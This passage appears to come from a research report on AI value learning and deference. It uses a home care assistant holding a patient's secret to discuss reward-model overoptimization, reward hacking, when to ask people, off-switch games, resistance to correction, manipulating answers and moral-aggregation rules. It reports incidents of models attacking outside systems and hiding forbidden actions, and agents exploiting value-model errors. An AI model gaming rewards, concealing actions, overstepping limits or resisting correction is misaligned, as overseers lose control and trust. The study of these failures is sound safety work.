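Reasons may help because examples of good behavior are compatible with more than one set of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different written specifications, then gave them identical training in good behavior. The models could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had learned about first. A hundred examples of an assistant keeping a patient's medical secret from relatives could teach it to respect patients' wishes or to avoid relatives, and an explanation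 makes one of these lessons more likely than the other.

Narrower moral reasoning can also transfer to new dilemmas. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to reason in one moral tradition at a time. They rewarded the model mainly for choosing the action that fitted the tradition, and partly for using words associated with that tradition. On 50 unseen dilemmas from the same collection, the model's alignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.96 for utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes, and to 0.66 for deontology, which judges them by duties. The score didn't improve for virtue ethics, which the model already favored. These results are somewhat optimistic because they are the best scores from any point in training. Another language model had also decided which action each tradition supports.

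Later experience with Claude has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judged in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, had been investigating real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. This judgment is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that direct training on refusals transferred badly and that better text transferred further, but measured this on a limited set of tests. They also warned that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. For an agent with access to medical records, the December judgment deserves more weight because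 it draws on how newer models behaved outside such tests.

People can at least read what an agent writes when it reasons in text. They can see whether the care assistant considered the man's request before it rang his daughter. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the text may leave out what determined the action. Training on written values also doesn't provide an estimate of how many people would object. Developers could supply that estimate by having the agent read the value model's prediction before it decides.

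### Overoptimization

The harder an agent searches for actions that a value model rates highly, the more likely it is to find the model's mistakes. Suppose the assistant comes up with 1,000 plans for persuading the man to talk to his daughter. The value model predicts people's ratings correctly for 999 of them, the best of which gets +3. The remaining plan is to frighten him with an invented story about a patient who died. People would rate it −10, but the value model, whose training data included nothing like it, predicts +8.

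If the assistant considers ten of these plans at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the invented story. If it considers all 1,000, it will choose the story every time. The value model is right about 99.9% of the plans in either case. Training against a learned score has the same effect as searching, because the agent tries many actions and repeats the ones that score well. An agent trained under a conscience, for example, can learn to prefer harmful actions that the classifier fails to flag.

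Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Repeatedly asking people would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its answers and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the language model generated many answers and kept the best one, the large model's score followed

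R(d) = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the language model's original ones (it is the square root of a standard distance between probability distributions, the KL divergence). The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the errors catch up. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Larger reward models and more data made the problem less severe.

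In a more recent example, from the Claude experiments, a learned score failed on unfamiliar cases. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting their training examples with the preference model, Anthropic's name for the reward model it used to train Claude. This worked less well than simply checking that the assistant had refused. They think the preference model wasn't well calibrated for dilemmas of this kind. If so, selecting the highest-scoring examples favors those it overrates.

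*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports results from a much simpler setting, a small grid with a goal and a trap. Entering the trap earns the agent a positive reward but lowers its score on the true objective. An ordinary learning agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode, collecting a reward of 57.8 while scoring −19.8 on the true objective.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

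One remedy is to trust a high score less when it is uncertain. The reward-discounting paper replaces an action's estimated value μ with

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ<sub>m</sub> + βσ<sub>h</sub>))

where σ<sub>m</sub> is the spread of estimates across an ensemble, σ<sub>h</sub> is the spread of human raters' scores, and λ, α and β set how much each spread counts. With the paper's settings, this simplifies to μ / (1 + σ<sub>m</sub> + σ<sub>h</sub>).

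Suppose the assistant's best honest plan has a score of 3 and a total spread of 0.5, so its discounted score J is 2. If the invented story has a score of 8 and a total spread of 9, its discounted score is 0.8, and the assistant chooses the honest plan. If the story's spread is only 1, its discounted score is 4, and the assistant still tells the story and frightens the man.

In the grid, discounting reduced visits to the trap from about 16 per episode to almost none. Measuring both kinds of uncertainty without discounting left 13.5 visits. Discounting for the ensemble's uncertainty alone left 4, and discounting for the raters' disagreement alone left 9. The agent's true score rose from −19.8 to −4.0. The paper reports that the gap between the agent's reward and its true score shrank from 77.6 to 3.2, but the figures it gives for the two with discounting (9.1 and −4.0) differ by 13.1.

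The method assumes that a reward's error is limited by its uncertainty:

average |predicted reward − true reward| ≤ f(σ<sub>m</sub>, σ<sub>h</sub>)

where f increases with both spreads. If the spreads are small, the error must be small too. The experiment was favorable to this assumption because the raters were simulated, and the researcher made one of them especially erratic about the trap. Real raters might all approve of the trap, as when a dishonest but charming message fools everyone who reads it. The ensemble could also agree on a wrong prediction. Discounting then makes matters worse in one respect, since it steers the agent away from doubtful plans and toward plans on which the models are confidently wrong.

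When values are negative, as many moral ratings are, the formula also makes uncertain actions look better, because dividing a negative number by a larger number brings it closer to zero. Keeping the man's secret has an expected value of −5 and a spread among raters of about 12. Even if the ensemble is certain, the discounted score is −5/13, or about −0.4, so the assistant would prefer secrecy to a mildly annoying reminder that everybody rates −1. The paper's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score applies only to positive values. Subtracting a multiple of the spread would avoid this problem, though the paper argues that subtraction makes learning less stable.

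Disagreement among raters isn't an error in the reward, either. Suppose the man refuses an ambulance in advance and then collapses, and 60% of people rate calling one +10 while 40% rate it −2. The average is 5.2 and the spread is about 5.9, so the discounted score is below 0.8. An assistant following the formula would instead choose a bland action that everyone rates +1. A penalty for the ensemble's uncertainty is easier to defend, because that uncertainty is at least a reason to doubt the prediction.

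Developers can test whether an agent is overoptimizing by having it choose the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 plans and asking people to rate each choice. If the value model's predicted ratings keep rising while people's ratings fall, developers should limit the search to the number of plans at which the two still agree, and add the plans the model overrated to its training data.

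## When to ask a person instead of relying on the model

Suppose the care assistant has tried to persuade the man to tell his daughter, and he has refused. The assistant can still tell her, which has an expected value of −2, or keep the secret, which has an expected value of −5. Those figures come from a survey of many people. The assistant doesn't know which view this family holds, but a nurse who has known them for years might.

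### What an answer is worth

If the assistant acts now, the best it can expect is −2. To value the nurse's answer, treat the survey shares as probabilities for this family. There is a 60% chance that the family puts privacy first, in which case the assistant keeps the secret, at +5. There is a 40% chance that it puts safety first, in which case the assistant tells the daughter, at +10. With the answer, the expected value is

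0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7

so the answer is worth 7 − (−2) = 9. The assistant should ask if the question costs less than that, counting the nurse's time, the delay and the man's embarrassment. If waiting costs 3 a day, for example, the question isn't worth asking when the answer will take more than three days.

The value falls if the answer is unreliable or the question does harm.

| Question | Value |
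|---|---|
| The nurse is always right about the family | 9 |
| The nurse is right 80% of the time | 4.8 |
| The nurse is right 57% of the time | 0 |
| The assistant asks the daughter in general terms, and half the time she guesses the secret | 4.5 |
| The people affected are themselves split 60–40 | 0 |

If the nurse is right with probability r, the nurse's answer is worth 21r − 12. This is zero when r is about 57%, because the assistant would then do just as well to tell the daughter regardless of the answer. If the daughter guesses the secret, the assistant ends up at −2, the same as if it had told her, so asking gained nothing.

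In the last row, the weights are the shares of people who hold each view. All their views count, and the assistant already knows the shares. Telling the daughter still scores −2 and secrecy −5. Secrecy would become the better choice only if the privacy group grew to more than two-thirds, and one more opinion can't change the shares that much. Asking therefore has no value here, even though people disagree a great deal.

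The case would be different if the model had little data, such as a survey of only five people that put the privacy share at 57%. One more vote for secrecy would raise the share only to 62.5%, but three more would raise it to 70% and change the action. An agent that considers only the value of the next question would wrongly conclude that asking was pointless.

An assistant should therefore ask when the answer could improve its decision enough to justify the question, rather than whenever it is uncertain. This sometimes means asking when the model is fairly confident. If the assistant were 95% sure that the family put privacy first, certainty would still improve the expected outcome by 1.5, which is enough to justify a quick question.

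*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that an answer has no value as information if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what the agent is authorized to do, or the value of its actions. Authorization matters here because the man's answer is more than one opinion among many. If he says "all right, you tell her", he has given permission even though he has hardly changed the distribution of opinion.

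### Deferral rules for agents

Several groups built this calculation into agents in 2026. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model list what the user might want, assign a probability to each possibility, and simulate the answers to a few candidate questions. The value of a question is

Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) × max<sub>a</sub> EU(a | y) − max<sub>a</sub> EU(a)

where y is a possible answer and EU(a) is the expected utility of action a. The agent asks the question with the highest value after costs, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

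Many agents instead ask until their confidence passes a threshold, such as 90%, which ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared the two rules in a guessing game where naming the right animal earned 1 point and diagnosing the right disease earned 10. When the penalty for asking was small, their rule scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across this game, flight recommendation and online shopping. But the method takes the utilities as given. The care assistant would have to get them from its value model, and an error there would distort its decisions about both asking and acting.

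An agent can also learn by acting and being corrected. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares this with asking first. If the assistant brings the wrong cup, the man can say so, and asking first would have saved little, but no correction can undo a disclosure to his daughter. On a household planning task, the method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would react to the questions.

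Sometimes the missing information is a fact about the world that the user doesn't know. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 19,000 steps from simulated customer service tasks and found that 89% of the missing information was about the world, such as a booking record, and 11% was about the user. The paper's agent generates several interpretations of what the user wants and predicts its next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, it asks the user. If they don't, but the best action is still unclear, it looks for more information about the world.

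Suppose the man says, "Sort out my pills." He might mean "reorder them" or "take them away", and only he can say which. If he clearly wants them reordered but the assistant doesn't know whether the prescription is still valid, it should ring the pharmacy. Li and colleagues' agent completed more tasks than earlier methods and took about two fewer steps, but it succeeded only 28% of the time with the small models they used. The 89% figure probably overstates how much a care assistant could look up, because airlines and shops keep records of most of what their agents need.

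The evidence that such rules reduce the number of questions is stronger than the evidence that they ask at the right moments. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studied an agent that could ask a language model for advice while learning simple navigation tasks. The agent asked only when a cautious estimate of the advice's value exceeded the penalty for asking. On one task, it made about 80 requests, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that always asked, and did slightly better than an agent that never asked. Always asking was worse than never asking, because bad advice overrode what the agent had learned. But an agent that made the same number of requests early in each episode did just as well as the one that used the rule. On a second task, where advice didn't help, the agent using the rule still asked about 60 times.

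An agent can also ask about part of a decision. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, derived a rule for choosing which factors to refer to a human expert. In its simplest form, the value of asking about factor j is

(effect on the outcome)<sup>2</sup> × (variation in human judgments that the AI's own assessment leaves unexplained)

Under this rule, the system doesn't need to ask a person to correct a consistent bias. If the AI always rates a factor too highly by the same amount, the system can subtract the difference. In a test on 3,408 research papers, human judgments on three of ten aspects, combined with AI ratings, predicted reviewers' scores almost as well as human judgments on all ten. A language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, so the figures are probably optimistic. Similarly, the assistant could ask the nurse only whether the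 man understands the risk, if that factor matters most and its model predicts it worst.

### The cost of attention

If one nurse supervises AI assistants in twenty homes, each question delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and can either ask or search records. The paper proves that no ranking computed separately for each agent is optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue. An agent with other work may be right to ask early, because it can do that work while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

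Failed searches make asking more attractive. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

pα(1 − α)<sup>k</sup> / (1 − p + p(1 − α)<sup>k</sup>)

where p is the initial probability that the records contain the answer and α is the chance that one search finds it if they do. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the chance falls from 30% on the first search to 17% on the second and 8% on the third. If the assistant is looking for a doctor's note about the medicine, it should soon stop and ring the surgery. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18–31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

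Asking too often also makes the answers worse. *Safety Sentry* (2026) cites long-standing research on alarm fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation prompts stop reading them. If a nurse approves forty requests a day without reading them, those approvals provide no information, and another request may not provide any either.

### How often current models ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action. The models could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They acted in 20–59% of cases where at least two of three student annotators would have held back. They also held back in 19–29% of cases where the annotators would have acted, so just making models more cautious would not fix the problem. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on the models' choices, which is a bad sign for assistants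 trusted with private information.

All ten models asked less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. One asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when using tools. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways (for instance, the tool setting never mentioned permission). But developers shouldn't assume that a model will ask just because it says it would. Pochampally tested three models on cases that written rules settled, and they made the right choice at least 97% of the time.

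Other studies also find that models ask too few questions. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, report that models often answer requests that leave out critical details, and that training with explicit criteria for good questions reduces this. *AgentAbstain* cites one benchmark on which ten models asked too little, a problem that grew as conversations got longer, and another on which agents invented missing details instead of asking. More thinking doesn't seem to help by itself, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

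People can't be relied on to notice when a model should have asked a question. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which piece to place. Three models asked for clarification on only 3.5–16.7% of turns. The researchers also had 210 people judge recorded moves, giving each group different information. The group that saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves. Another group accepted 36%, after seeing messages that described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on turns where the AI was wrong. The researchers had to select those turns themselves, because doubts based on the model's own uncertainty were so poorly targeted that they could do more harm than good.

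Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. This is a problem for every rule that starts from the agent's own probabilities. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent should defer when a person's intervention would change the outcome, which is often before the agent commits to a course of action rather than when it is most uncertain.

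### Assistance games and the off switch

A related question is whether the agent would accept being stopped. An assistance game is a formal model of an agent that helps a person whose goals it doesn't know. The person and the agent share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The agent helps while it learns, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning it only watches. The person can also choose actions that teach the agent.

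*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this model to analyze a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person and is unsure what U is.

| Robot's choice | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | The action goes ahead | E[U] |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | A rational person allows it only if U is positive | E[max(U, 0)] |

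max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of either other choice. If the action could turn out good or bad, waiting is strictly better, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

The man's case gives the same result. Let U be how much better it is to tell the daughter than to keep the secret. For a privacy-first family, U is −10 − 5 = −15, and for a safety-first family it is 10 − (−20) = 30. Telling her at once is worth 0.6 × (−15) + 0.4 × 30 = 3 more than secrecy. If the assistant proposes telling her and someone who knows the family can veto it, the expected gain over secrecy is 0.4 × 30 = 12. The difference of 9 equals the value of the nurse's answer, because the decision to veto or not gives the same information about the family.

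The proof assumes that the person vetoes the right things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In the man's case, an assistant that thought the person with the veto was right less than 57% of the time would expect to do better by ignoring the veto. An agent that underestimates people's judgment would therefore resist correction because it calculates that resisting is better for them.

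Assistance games are also hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version. In the long run, the person and the assistant earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of fixed strategies would earn, and guaranteeing more is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows an algorithm, and an elderly man at home won't do that.

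### Fully updated deference

The robot's reason to wait depends on its uncertainty, and learning reduces it. If the assistant becomes 99% sure that the family puts privacy first, perfect information about the family is worth only 0.3, and at 99.9% it is worth 0.03. Deferring at 99% confidence to a person who is right 95% of the time has an expected loss of about 0.46, because that person is more likely to overrule the assistant wrongly than to catch its mistake.

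The problem of fully updated deference is that once an agent thinks it has learned all it can from people, it no longer has a reason to let them stop it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection to the assistance-game approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute, illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is uncertain about the color and might readily ask people, but no answer about colors would make it reconsider making paperclips.

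People want an off switch mainly for cases where an agent has failed to learn what they want. An agent that has learned this correctly doesn't need to defer, because it will do what they want anyway. But an agent that has confidently learned the wrong values has the same reason to ignore people as one that has learned the right values.

Another reply is that the agent will never be certain, since behavior alone can't separate a person's values from their mistakes. But an agent that is always uncertain may still not defer. If no answer could distinguish the remaining possibilities, asking has no value, as when the family was split, so the agent would average over the possibilities and act.

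The hard case is a misspecified model, in which the agent's assumptions about people or their goals are wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how little it takes. A person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape the person wants, the only useful next move is to put a block at the side. For the other shape, a block at the side or on top would do. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, so when it sees a block at the side, its belief in the right shape rises from b to at most

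2b / (1 + b)

If b starts at 25%, it reaches only 40%, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would be even stronger evidence for the wrong shape. Whenever b starts below one-third, the person has no move that can correct the robot.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this with a robot that expects people to choose informative moves. It infers the right shape in one step, because someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top. They prove that this works when each goal has a move that distinguishes it from the others. The method wouldn't help if the person's real goal were missing from the robot's list of possible goals. For example, if the assistant considers only privacy and safety, it may misread a man who is dying and has decided to stop treatment.

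Uncertainty about values therefore gives an agent a good reason to defer to people while it is learning, but it doesn't reliably protect against the agent learning the wrong values. To guard against that, developers need a requirement that doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of how useful a person's answer would be, such as a written rule that the assistant may never disclose a diagnosis without permission.

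### Random checks

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a scheme that also doesn't use the agent's confidence to decide when to ask. The agent predicts what a person would say if asked and normally acts on that prediction. In a small random share of cases, it asks the person before acting, follows the answer, and trains its predictor on it. The agent can't tell in advance when it will ask, so it has to predict well in every case.

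Asking a person also gives a value model new data from the cases the agent actually meets. But an agent that asks only when it expects to learn something would collect no data on the cases where it is confidently wrong. Suppose the model misjudges every case about medical secrets, and assistants across a city meet 300 of them. If each case has a 1% chance of being checked with a person, there is about a 95% chance that at least one check will reveal the mistake.

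On average, though, 297 of those secrets would go unchecked. Random checks are bad at preventing rare disasters, though they are good at finding common errors. A sensible system would always ask a person when the calculated value is high or the action can't be undone, and check the remaining cases at random to test its calculations.

### When doing nothing is not safe

If nobody answers, the agent can wait. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that an AI that recognizes people disagree about a question can choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They admit an exception for cases like a driver whose brakes fail and who must quickly swerve left or right around an obstacle. But they think an AI can usually choose not to act when the long-term stakes are high, and that inaction at least leaves the world as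 it would have been without a powerful AI.

For the care assistant, doing nothing means keeping the secret, which has the lowest expected value of the three original actions. The assistant is already involved, because the man has confided in it and his daughter may be relying on it to notice problems. The value model should therefore rate waiting as an option with its own downsides, and the agent should not choose it by default whenever it is in doubt.

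Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models on dilemmas where waiting also has consequences. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for lawyers to review the matter. The researchers checked whether a model chose consistently when they reworded the case without changing any relevant fact, and they treated neither choice as correct. Rewording alone shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was coherent across all three dilemmas. If the wording of a report determines whether an agent waits or acts, waiting for human review isn't a safe fallback.

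### Influence on the answers

An agent that learns from people's answers may gain by steering them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, named this problem for agents that update their own values as they learn. In the man's case, the assistant can achieve +5 for a privacy-first family and +10 for a safety-first one. If it scores itself by the family's answer, it expects 7 from a neutral question. It could expect 10 from asking "You wouldn't want your father to die, would you?", assuming every family then answers that safety comes first. It would then tell every daughter, and the expected value by the families' actual values would be −2.

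An agent that reasoned correctly would know that the answer to a leading question is uninformative and would give it no weight. This solves the problem only if the family's values stay the same. If months of anxious reminders lead a family that once put privacy first to prioritize safety instead, their answer is sincere, and the assistant satisfies the values they now have.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should optimize when people's preferences can change, including optimizing for their initial preferences or their final ones. Each definition either allowed the AI to influence people's preferences in ways that seem objectionable or made it too cautious to be useful. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoided this problem in their learning guarantees by assuming that preferences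 may change over time, but not in response to the interaction. They also proved that learning faces fundamental limits without that assumption.

Developers can still detect some influence. They could have someone other than the assistant write its questions, and randomly assign families to opposite wordings of each question. They could also survey families before they get the assistant and again six months later, and compare them with similar families who don't have one. If the families with an assistant move toward the values it can most easily satisfy, the developers should stop training the value model on their answers until they know why.

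## Choosing an action when people's values conflict

Suppose the man refuses to tell his daughter and nobody answers the assistant's questions. The assistant then needs an aggregation rule to turn the conflicting ratings into one choice. Different reasonable rules lead to different choices.

| Rule | If it can only tell or keep | If it can also persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest group | Keep the secret | Keep the secret |
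| Highest expected value | Tell (−2 against −5) | Persuade (+1.6) |
| Equal variance | Keep (+0.2 against −0.2) | Persuade (+0.41) |
| Best worst case | Tell (−10 against −20) | Persuade (+1) |

"Best worst case" compares the lowest rating that each action gets from either group. "Equal variance" gives both groups' ratings the same spread before weighting them. The developers subtract each group's average rating from its ratings and divide the results by the group's standard deviation. With two options, the privacy group's −10 and +5 become −1 and +1, and the safety group's +10 and −20 become +1 and −1. Keeping the secret then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

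Rescaling the ratings of two options within a single decision always produces −1 and +1, so equal variance is the same as majority voting here. It removes the difference between the safety group's 30-point gap in ratings and the privacy group's 15-point gap.

When persuasion is also a possible action, only rules that ignore how strongly people feel still lead to keeping the secret. These include the Borda count, which ordinary reward models follow. Developers who can't agree on a rule might do better to look for another possible action.

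### Comparing strengths of value

The expected values assume that a point means the same to both groups. If it doesn't, the developers should multiply the safety group's ratings by some number k to put them on the privacy group's scale. Telling the daughter is then worth −6 + 4k and keeping the secret 3 − 8k, so telling is better than keeping the secret only if k is above 0.75, meaning the safety group's numbers are less than a third too high. Persuasion is much less sensitive to k and remains the best option for any k between about 0.21 and 2.

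We can't infer k from the ratings. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same problem for moral theories. Under a theory, one difference between options can be twice as large as another, but multiplying all the theory's numbers by ten changes none of its recommendations.

A judgment that two theories share may not set an exchange rate between their units of value. Utilitarianism adds up wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Both hold that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives people nine more years, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit. For a 64-year-old, it is still worth 9 utilitarian units but only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 prioritarian units. One prioritarian unit therefore equals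 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend different rules for different situations. They maximize expected choiceworthiness when theories share a scale, which means taking the expected value with one's confidence in each theory as the weights. They use the Borda count when theories only rank the options. When theories measure how much better one option is than another but share no common scale, they give each theory's ratings the same variance, because they think this gives each theory "equal say". Their first argument for this is that a theory that rates all options the same has no influence on the choice, and a theory's influence grows with the distance of its ratings from such uniform ratings, as measured by the standard deviation. Their second argument, which they find more compelling, measures a theory's influence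 by how much a small increase in one's confidence in it should improve the decision by that theory's own standards. Only equal variance makes this expected improvement the same for every theory.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart had proposed equalizing the distance between each theory's best and worst options instead. This can give far too much influence to a theory that puts nearly everything into two categories. In one example, Sophie has 1% confidence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If the two theories' ranges are equal across all possible decisions, one lie counts as much as those 10 billion lives, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

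Equal say may suit groups of people better than it suits theories, because developers can be unfair to people. MacAskill and colleagues concede that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and defend equal say as a way to stay neutral. However, equal say can give too little weight to a group that really does have more at stake. Rescaling over many decisions instead of one reduces this problem. If both groups' ratings had a standard deviation of 10 across everything the assistant does, telling the daughter would win again, because 0.4 × 30/10 = 1.2 is more than 0.6 × 15/10 = 0.9. The developers would need ratings from both groups on many other cases to estimate the actual standard deviations.

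Expected value has the opposite weakness, which philosophers call fanaticism. If one rater in a hundred gave persuasion −1,000 and the other two options 0, persuasion's average would fall to about −8.4 and the assistant would tell the daughter. Under equal variance, those raters would barely affect the choice. Raters also have a reason to exaggerate if they know that the developers will average their numbers.

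### Voting agents in trolley worlds

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested such rules on agents in small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. They counted everyone harmed under utilitarianism, but only harm that the agent caused under deontology. They set the credence (degree of belief) in each theory and varied it between runs.

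In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and receives an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. In a single trolley problem, each learner used its whole budget on its favorite action, so the theory with more credence won no matter how many people were on the track. When the same budget had to cover two trolley problems in a row, the number of people made some difference, because a learner could save votes for the decision with higher stakes.

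Nash voting also failed to choose compromise options. In one world, the agent could do nothing, push a large man onto the track, or flip a switch that would divert the trolley toward two people.

| Theory | Do nothing | Push the man | Flip the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −(number on the track) | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0 | −4 | −1 |

Flipping the switch is similar to persuasion in the man's case because, with more than two people on the track, it ranks first under neither theory but is acceptable under both. Nash voting almost never chose it. Equal variance chose it when the credences in the two theories were fairly close, and did so more readily as the number of people on the track rose.

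But equal variance has a different flaw, because adding an option that neither theory favors can change what the agent does. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, rated −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, and the agent then did nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch. The −300 increases the variance of the utilitarian ratings, so the differences between the other options shrink when the agent rescales them.

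The same thing can happen to the care assistant when persuasion isn't available. Suppose its options include posting the man's medical records online, which the privacy group rates −100 and the safety group −30. Under equal variance, telling the daughter now scores 0.87 and keeping the secret 0.36, so adding an option that nobody would choose reverses the decision. Developers could delete such options by hand, but Ecoffet and Lehman warn that harder cases may have no obvious option to delete.

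Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, explains why these flaws are hard to remove. With three or more options, any rule that uses only rankings, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let a single voter decide everything. The theorem doesn't apply to adding up ratings on a common scale, but that method assumes such a scale exists. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that people might provide the scale, for example by judging how an agent should act in a range of cases where theories conflict.

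### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining that each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed this idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their version, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to make concessions to a minority.

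In the man's case, if the groups fail to agree, there is a 60% chance that the assistant keeps the secret and a 40% chance that it tells the daughter. This lottery is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1 to the privacy group and 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10 = −8 to the safety group. Both groups rate persuasion higher than the lottery, so both gain by voting for it. The lottery also gives the bargain a starting point, which would otherwise depend on what the assistant does by default.

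A parliament can accept compromises that maximizing expected value would rule out. Suppose persuasion has failed and the only other option is to wait a week, which the privacy group rates 0 and the safety group −7. Both groups prefer waiting to the lottery, but waiting has an expected value of −2.8, which is below the −2 for telling the daughter. Newberry and Ord count this readiness to compromise as an advantage, while someone who trusts the common scale would call it a mistake.

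The main objection is that a parliament can decide badly when it takes decisions one at a time. Suppose three equal groups vote on three proposals, each of which gives two groups 1 point and takes 3 points from the third, with a different group losing each time. A majority favors each proposal, but if all three pass, every group ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Negotiating over all three proposals together solves this, but no parliament could negotiate over every decision an assistant will ever make. Other methods have the same problem. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda count, equal variance and following the most probable theory can all recommend sequences of choices that are worse than an alternative by the standards of every theory involved.

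If language models play the delegates, the simulated parliament could add a bias of its own to the delegates' views. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that identical models made more utilitarian judgments about moral cases when they discussed them in a group than when they judged them alone. Human groups show a similar shift, but the causes seemed to differ between models and mostly didn't match the human ones.

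### Population shares as degrees of belief

The theory of moral uncertainty concerns one person's confidence in different moral views. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, replaced that confidence with the share of the population that holds each view. They fitted a latent class model, which uses people's choices to sort them into a few types with similar values, and scored each action by

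V(action) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(t) × V<sub>t</sub>(action)

where P(t) is the share of people in type t and V<sub>t</sub> is that type's estimated value for the action. They compared this "morally uncertain" AI with one that had a single set of values for everybody, using an imaginary society in which AI systems choose public policies. The two systems sometimes chose different policies. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not that the uncertain AI chose better.

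The formula also needs every type's values to be on a common scale, and the model's scale is questionable because it is based on how consistently people choose. If one type picks secrecy over telling 90% of the time, the estimated gap in value between the options is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If another type picks secrecy 60% of the time, the gap is about 0.4. The larger gap might mean that the first type cares more, or just that they answered more carefully.

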